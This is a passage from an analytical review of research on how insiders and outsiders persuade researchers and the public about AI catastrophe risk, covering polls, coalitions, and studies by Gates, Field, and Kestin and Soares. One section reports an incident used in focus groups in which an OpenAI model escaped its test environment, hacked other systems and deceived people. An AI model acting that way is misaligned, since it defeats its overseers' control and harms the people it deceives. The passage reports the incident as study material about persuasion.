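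Opponents treat the same history as evidence of a hidden campaign. In *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, Crozier (2026) questions the groups' independence on the grounds that allies of the company back them.

The early spending is good evidence that effective altruists took the danger seriously before most of the field did, but not good evidence that they were right. It also makes some insiders' warnings less independent than they look, because a safety researcher who entered the field on an effective altruist grant may have shared the donor's views from the start.

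### Attempts to widen the group

In spring 2026, several public figures who agree on little else endorsed a declaration of priorities for AI policy, including "Keeping Humans In Charge" and "Accountability for AI companies". The endorsers included Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist; Glenn Beck, a conservative broadcaster; Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate; and Sanders. Labour unions and a conservative think tank also signed.

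A conservative who would ignore a rationalist may listen to Beck, and Bannon's name makes it harder to present the cause as left-wing. But a Beck listener may also like the declaration less after seeing Sanders's name on it. Nobody appears to have measured either effect. The signatories also endorsed something weaker than a warning of catastrophe, and The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that they do not necessarily share the movement's most extreme fears.

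AI safety groups have also begun to pay or train people who already have an audience. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, drew just over 8,000 total views on its YouTube channel's videos in 2025 and 2026, while one episode of Hank Green's science show that it sponsored drew 1.8 million. An eight-week fellowship in Berkeley supported about a dozen creators, who had to devote 60% of their posts to AI's effects on society. One of them, Janet Oganah, was born in Kenya, and about 70% of her audience are women. Effective altruists are about 69% male and 75% white, so she can speak as an insider to people who would see most effective altruists as outsiders.

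Sponsorship can reduce a messenger's standing with an audience, as AI Impacts found. Green said he leans towards thinking it silly that AI would kill us. That should help convince viewers that ControlAI did not buy his opinion, but it is not the warning ControlAI wants to spread.

The newest alliance, between rival companies, may do less to widen the group. Altman and Amodei, who run competing laboratories, both issued warnings in September 2026. Their agreement might impress engineers who know how fiercely the companies compete. But three quarters of Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies, and to them both men belong to the same out-group.

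### Speaking to several audiences at once

A warning seldom stays with the audience its speaker had in mind. Jacob Coxon's resignation put AI safety in the spotlight, as Perrigo (2026) reported in *The AI Tipping Point*. Academic researchers could hear him as a colleague, and Anthropic's staff as someone who had walked out. Two days after he resigned, Stauffer (2026) was asking readers of a conservative website whether the doomsday warnings were a *Real Threat or PR Stunt?*

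The same credential can therefore make a speaker more persuasive to one audience and less persuasive to another. Suppose that introducing a speaker as "formerly of Anthropic" raises the share of liberals who accept a warning by 6 percentage points and lowers the share of conservatives by 4 (the numbers are invented). In a crowd of 400 liberals and 600 conservatives, 24 more liberals and 24 fewer conservatives would accept the warning. The introduction would appear to make no difference if it were tested on the whole crowd, but would look helpful if it were tested only on liberals.

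Changing the introduction for each audience is risky, because recordings can reach other audiences. Someone who says "we researchers" at a conference and "we ordinary people" on a podcast will seem to be telling each audience what it wants to hear. It is safer to use one accurate description that few audiences resent. "University AI researcher" is probably the best available, since the public trusts university researchers more than company leaders and machine learning academics would see the speaker as a colleague. A speaker without a university post has fewer good options. Ladish tells strangers in bars and airports that he is an AI researcher, and he advises other speakers against terms like "mesa-optimizer", a trained system that pursues goals of its own, because people outside the safety community don't understand them.

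Speakers with ties to effective altruism also have to decide whether to mention those ties. Disclosing them may lose some listeners at once, but if a speaker stays silent, a journalist who finds the connection later can present it as a secret. Rösler and colleagues found that people judged outsiders' intentions less harshly when the outsiders stated their motives, which is some reason to disclose. Denouncing the movement, the option Grace mentioned, might help with officials who attack it, but the speaker would lose friends in the laboratories.

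Several speakers from different groups can each vouch for the same claim to their own side, as the signatories of the declaration did, but they have to keep to what they all believe. Those shared beliefs may be enough to win support for a modest law. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, more than the 73% who were concerned about human survival. A speaker can argue for such standards without mentioning the probability of extinction. That is harder for someone who wants all companies to stop training new models, because few people would accept a halt without believing in the danger.

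## What has been measured about AI warnings from insiders and outsiders

Polls can show which speakers people trust, but to learn whether a trusted speaker changes anyone's mind, researchers have to give people a warning and record how they respond. A few have done this with warnings about AI, testing machine learning researchers first and the public more recently. No published experiment appears to have given people the same warning of AI catastrophe attributed to different speakers. In the existing studies, either the text changed along with the speaker or the message concerned a milder problem.

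### What machine learning researchers like to read

In 2022, Vael Gates and a colleague had 28 people who had published at leading machine learning conferences read or watch eight introductions to AI safety. Participants rated how much they liked and agreed with each one and how informative it was. They preferred introductions aimed at their own field, which tended to be more technical, less philosophical and made by machine learning researchers.

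Participants' favourite reading was a series of posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley. A talk by Gates about researchers' views of AI came second, followed by pieces by three AI researchers, Sam Bowman, John Schulman and Stuart Russell. An essay by Ajeya Cotra and a talk by Joe Carlsmith, who both worked for Open Philanthropy, came near the bottom, though effective altruists tend to like both pieces. One complaint about the readings was that participants wanted to hear from AI researchers.

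John Turner's theory would predict this ranking, since it holds that people find members of their own group more persuasive. But the writers also differed in style and content. Carlsmith and Cotra were more direct about catastrophe than most of the writers participants preferred, and participants also complained about philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear. They may have preferred Steinhardt because he was a colleague, because he wrote in a style familiar to them, or because his claims were more modest.

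Two of the ratings give weak evidence on whether being an insider helps. Participants liked Steinhardt's posts best, even though the posts argued that researchers should take thought experiments about future AI seriously and participants disliked philosophy elsewhere. His membership of the field or his technical style may explain this. But Paul Christiano's introduction was not a favourite and was no more popular than Cotra's, even though he had worked on training language models at OpenAI.

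Because each author contributed only one text, more participants would have made the ranking of the eight texts more precise but would not have explained it. To find the reason for the ranking, Gates would have needed many texts from each kind of author, or the same text attributed to different authors.

The ratings also do not show whether anyone became more worried about AI. People can think well of a dissenter without changing their own opinion, as the Swiss experiment on foreigners' rights and Crano's leniency contract suggest. The pilot study supports the claim that researchers like warnings from their own field, but gives little evidence on whether those warnings persuade them.

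### What researchers said months after an interview

For another project, Gates interviewed 97 machine learning researchers in February and March 2022, 92 of them chosen from submissions to NeurIPS and ICML. The interviews covered opinions as well as tastes. At some point in the conversation, 55 of the 97 accepted the argument that highly intelligent systems would fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this would be dangerous.

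Five or six months later, 51% of those who responded to a follow-up said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. Crano's theory predicts lasting change when an in-group dissenter makes a strong case. But the follow-up had no comparison group, and participants judged for themselves whether they had changed. An interview also makes people answer questions, which Broockman and colleagues think encourages them to consider an issue carefully whoever is asking, so a conversation with a rationalist might have had the same effect.

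Some who did not want to work on the problem said they would need to see examples of it in current systems. Others said it was not their problem to solve, or that they had different skills and priorities. A more familiar speaker would not remove any of these obstacles, although a colleague might more easily explain how the problem relates to someone's existing work.

### A survey of AI experts and four random readings

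Severin Field's survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, comes closest to an experiment on who should warn researchers about catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and 111 (about 10%) took part.

Of these, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% agreed that people generally overstate such risks, so at least a fifth agreed with both statements. The 78% were only about 8% of the people Field contacted, and people interested in the subject were probably more likely to reply. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship that funded the survey.

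The least concerned participants were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts. For example, 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of those less familiar with it. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the safety literature than from rejecting it. If so, a clear explanation might matter more than who gives it.

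The correlations only weakly support that idea. The strongest one Field reports between familiarity and a belief about AI is −0.30, so familiarity accounts for about 9% of the variation in that belief. Familiarity was hardly related to whether participants thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. People who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it, so the worry may have come first. In Gates's interviews, about 25 of the 40 researchers who had heard of AI alignment (63%) accepted the argument about unintended behaviour, as did 30 of the 57 who had not (53%). That difference is small for samples of this size.

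After asking for their opinions, Field gave each participant one of four readings, chosen at random:

| Reading | Author | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| *Myths and Moonshine* | Stuart Russell, AI professor and textbook author | Why AI might not do what people want |
| *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* | Bill Joy, computer scientist | Dangers of new technologies, mostly other than AI |
| *Situational Awareness* | Leopold Aschenbrenner, former OpenAI researcher | A vivid scenario of the near future |
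| An article in *WIRED* | Will Knight, journalist | A way to block malicious uses of AI, with no mention of extinction |

Participants found Russell's piece the most convincing, and Field concludes that warnings backed by an expert were better received than alarming scenarios or news articles. After reading, participants became slightly more concerned about catastrophe on average, but the changes were not statistically significant, and the four groups responded similarly.

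Field interprets this as resistance to changing one's mind, but the experiment was too small to show whether that is right. 87 people reached the final part of the survey, or about 22 per reading. With two groups of that size, a difference has to be about 0.85 standard deviations to have an 80% chance of being detected, and most messenger effects are smaller. The comparison would have had about a 10% chance of detecting an advantage of 0.2 standard deviations for an expert's warning. Accounting for participants' earlier answers would improve the chance of detection, but not nearly enough.

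The readings would also be hard to interpret in a larger sample, because Russell and Aschenbrenner differed in reputation, tone and argument. Before joining OpenAI, Aschenbrenner had worked for the FTX Future Fund, which financed effective altruist causes, so some participants may have seen him as an outsider and others as a colleague. Several participants objected to the reasoning. One compared predictions based on growth in computing power to the futurist Ray Kurzweil's, and another complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". These would be fair criticisms of a weak argument from anyone, but Thürmer and McCrea's experiments suggest that people also find more to criticise when they dislike the source.

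The leniency contract predicts that researchers will find a fellow researcher's warning convincing without changing their opinions. To test that explanation, Field would have needed to check whether opinions on related issues moved more than those on catastrophe, or whether those on catastrophe moved later. Participants rated some statements on issues that a warning need not mention, such as whether some AIs may have welfare that people should care about. But Field collected all the ratings in one sitting, so the study could not detect delayed change.

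### An evening with Nate Soares

Studies of the public have focused more on outsiders' warnings. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, then the physicist Greg Kestin questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and then the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience taken just before and just after the event.

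About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change because the median can only move by a whole range. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of participants gave the same answer both times.

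People who knew less about the subject changed more.

| Earlier familiarity with the argument | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

People familiar with the argument had probably already considered most of what Soares said. Kestin and Soares suggest that the self-described experts may have engaged more with the counterarguments, such as the idea that language models learn human values from human writing. But only two of the ten experts lowered their estimate, so the group's decline could be due to chance.

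The event shows that a prominent outsider to machine learning can make an audience more worried, at least for an evening. It doesn't show whether a machine learning researcher would have done better or worse, because nobody else gave the talk. Participants could also guess which answers Soares hoped for, though the survey was anonymous. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If those he failed to convince were more likely to leave early, the increase would look larger than it was.

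Soares was not a dissenter in that room either. Before he spoke, 93% of the 89 participants already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. Theories of minority influence concern people whose audience mostly rejects their view, so the result is not evidence for or against them. The same talk at a machine learning conference would be a better test. When AI Impacts asked AI researchers a similar question about the probability of extinction in 2023, their median answer was 5%.

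Soares may also have gained credibility from the setting, since Harvard's Division of Science co-hosted the event and a Harvard physicist ran the discussion. Doug Hayhoe suggested that a speaker at an evangelical college can gain credibility in a similar way.

An earlier study by Alexia Georgiadis for the Existential Risk Observatory, described in *Paper Summary*, covered more speakers. It consisted of ten surveys of 50 people each in the United States and the Netherlands, and each survey used a different article or video. These included a video of Elon Musk warning about AI, a CNN clip on Stephen Hawking's view that AI could end the human race, and pieces from *Vox* and *Salon*. Across all ten surveys, participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

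Videos raised estimates more than articles did. The study is reasonable evidence that a single item can raise estimates in the short term, although it had no control group and people answered the same question minutes apart. It is weak evidence about the effect of any one messenger, so it can't show whether an industry insider like Musk, who runs AI companies, is more persuasive than a distinguished outsider like Hawking, a physicist. The items differed in length and style as well as in speaker, and the CNN clip also featured James Barrat.

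### A scientist or a journalist

The best-controlled experiment on messengers and AI tested messages about AI's effect on the environment. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to five groups. Two groups read that AI could cut energy use and emissions from buildings, and two read that AI might consume as much electricity as a whole country. In each pair, one group read that the information came from scientific research and the other that it came from a news article. The fifth group read nothing.

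On a scale from −100 to 100, the positive texts raised people's view of AI's environmental impact by about 20 points, and the negative ones lowered it by about 29. The source of the information made almost no difference.

| Text | Effect when the source was scientific | Effect when the source was a news article |
|---|---|---|
| AI saves energy | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI consumes energy | −28.4 | −30.4 |

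Brodeur and colleagues measured 14 outcomes and found a difference between the two sources on only one, a preference for an AI-enabled fridge (*p* = .036). If the outcomes were unrelated and the source never mattered, there would still be about a 51% chance of at least one result with *p* < .05.

The experiment was large enough to detect an advantage for scientists of about 0.2 standard deviations, the average advantage of experts in Simmonds and colleagues' analysis of health messages, so it is some evidence that credentials add little to a short text about AI. But both news versions described what researchers had found, so readers could attribute the findings to a scientist either way. Self-categorization theory makes no clear prediction here, because nothing suggested that the scientist or the journalist belonged to the reader's group.

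People who read the negative text, which was only about electricity, also expected AI to have a worse effect on humanity, by 10.5 points. Moscovici and Crano treated changes on related issues as typical of minority influence, but in this experiment such a change followed an ordinary factual message, alongside a larger change on the issue the message addressed. So if a warning about AI shifted opinions on related issues, that alone would not show that the audience had responded to the speaker as a dissenter.

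### Messages with no speaker

Some researchers have tested the content of AI warnings without naming a speaker. In October 2025, Trippenbach and his colleagues at the Seismic Foundation, which promotes concern about AI, and two other organisations showed 1,063 Americans short messages in sets of four. Participants picked the messages in each set that were most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. The 18 messages covered children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

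*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that messages about jobs and children did best and those about existential risk did worst. A message's theme mattered more than its tactic, and messages that described a tangible risk did better than those that appealed to what other people thought. This suggests that changing the subject of a warning might help an insider more than finding an insider to deliver it would help an outsider.

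That conclusion is limited because people compared the messages with one another, so the results show which was most compelling but not how much any of them changed opinions. The existential risk messages also had no speaker to vouch for them, and a speaker's authority might matter more for a remote danger than for job losses, because people have no experience of the danger to draw on. Trippenbach and colleagues also argue that a slogan like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" makes people defensive about death, but they acknowledge that nobody has tested this for AI. The Harvard audience did not seem to respond that way, although people who dislike the slogan probably would not have attended.

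*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) has a similar limitation. The experiment gives some participants a packet of articles about severe, large-scale risks from AI, and others packets that describe AI in more or less human terms. The packets differ in theme and wording, not in who is speaking, so the experiment can show whether alarming articles change people's views but not whether the speaker matters.

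In 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A survey asked Americans who disagreed with the statement why they did. About 36% said other problems mattered more, 23% did not believe AI would cause extinction, and 22% thought AI was not a threat yet. These common objections were to the claim rather than to the people who signed it. But some respondents may not have known who had signed, and people do not always know what shaped their opinions.

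The same surveys found that women were more likely than men to expect harm from AI and to support a pause in its development. Most of the prominent people warning about AI are men, so if people mainly took warnings from speakers like themselves, women should be less worried than men. The survey result agrees with Broockman and colleagues' finding that sharing a gender made canvassers no more persuasive. But women may have other reasons to worry, and might worry even more if more of the speakers were women.

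### An executive's warning and a real incident

Being an insider may help less when the audience distrusts the industry. In July 2026, warnings by Musk, Altman and Amodei did not convince the conservatives in the Engagious focus groups. Before the second round in August, the researchers replaced those warnings with an account of an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked other systems and deceived people. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the new script had a sizable persuasive effect, and that participants stopped seeing future dangers as implausible.

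The researchers had planned to make people worry about present problems before introducing catastrophe, and had not expected to need an example of actual harm. Their result fits Alvaro and Crano's advice that outsiders should rely on factual claims. People can accept that something has already happened without trusting the speaker's forecast, although they do have to trust whoever reported it.

But Engagious did not randomly assign people to the two scripts, and other things changed between the rounds. The second script admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, and replaced the argument that AI makes people dumber with the more popular claim that it is dehumanising. The incident may also have worked because it was vivid or new. An experiment could separate these explanations by describing the same incident in the words of an OpenAI employee, a university researcher and an effective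 altruist.

Polls suggest why an executive's word might persuade people less than evidence would. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 43% of 1,690 adults thought industry-drafted regulations were mainly for the companies' benefit, and 9% thought they were mainly to protect the public. Trippenbach and colleagues report that 42% of people in five countries believed AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% believed they did. Neither poll asked about warnings, and an executive who suggests rules has a more obvious selfish motive than an employee who resigns.

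### Direct tests and analogies

The theories make several predictions about insiders and outsiders who warn of AI catastrophe. Researchers have tested few of these predictions on AI, and most of the evidence comes from other topics.

| Claim | Evidence from messages about AI | Evidence from other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning researchers prefer reading warnings by colleagues | Ratings by 28 researchers, with style and content also varying | People rate messages from their own party more highly |
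| A colleague changes researchers' minds more than an outsider does | No clear test; Field's four readings differed in style and content as well as author | Mixed results among students and school pupils |
| Researchers resent criticism from outsiders more | None | Repeated experiments on nationality, race and universities |
| A dissenter's influence appears later or on related issues | Interviews with a follow-up but no comparison group | Experiments on abortion, gun control and other issues |
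| An expert persuades the public more than a non-expert | No difference between scientific and news sources on AI's energy use | A small average advantage in health messages |
| A warning against the speaker's own interest persuades more | None | Experiments on pollution, crime and climate change |

The analogy is strongest for resentment of outside criticism, because several teams have found the effect in very different groups. But the analogy would hold only if machine learning researchers saw criticism of their work as criticism of their group.

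The analogy is weaker for changes of opinion. In the classic experiments, participants usually read a short text on a subject they knew little about, or on a subject where nobody could prove them wrong. Machine learning researchers can test some claims about AI themselves, so they might rely less on the speaker's identity when judging those claims than when judging predictions that no experiment can check yet.

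It would be hard to recruit enough researchers for a direct test comparing equally expert insiders and outsiders. If researchers responded as rarely as they did to Field's survey, the organisers would have to invite almost 8,000 of them to have a good chance of detecting an advantage of 0.2 standard deviations.
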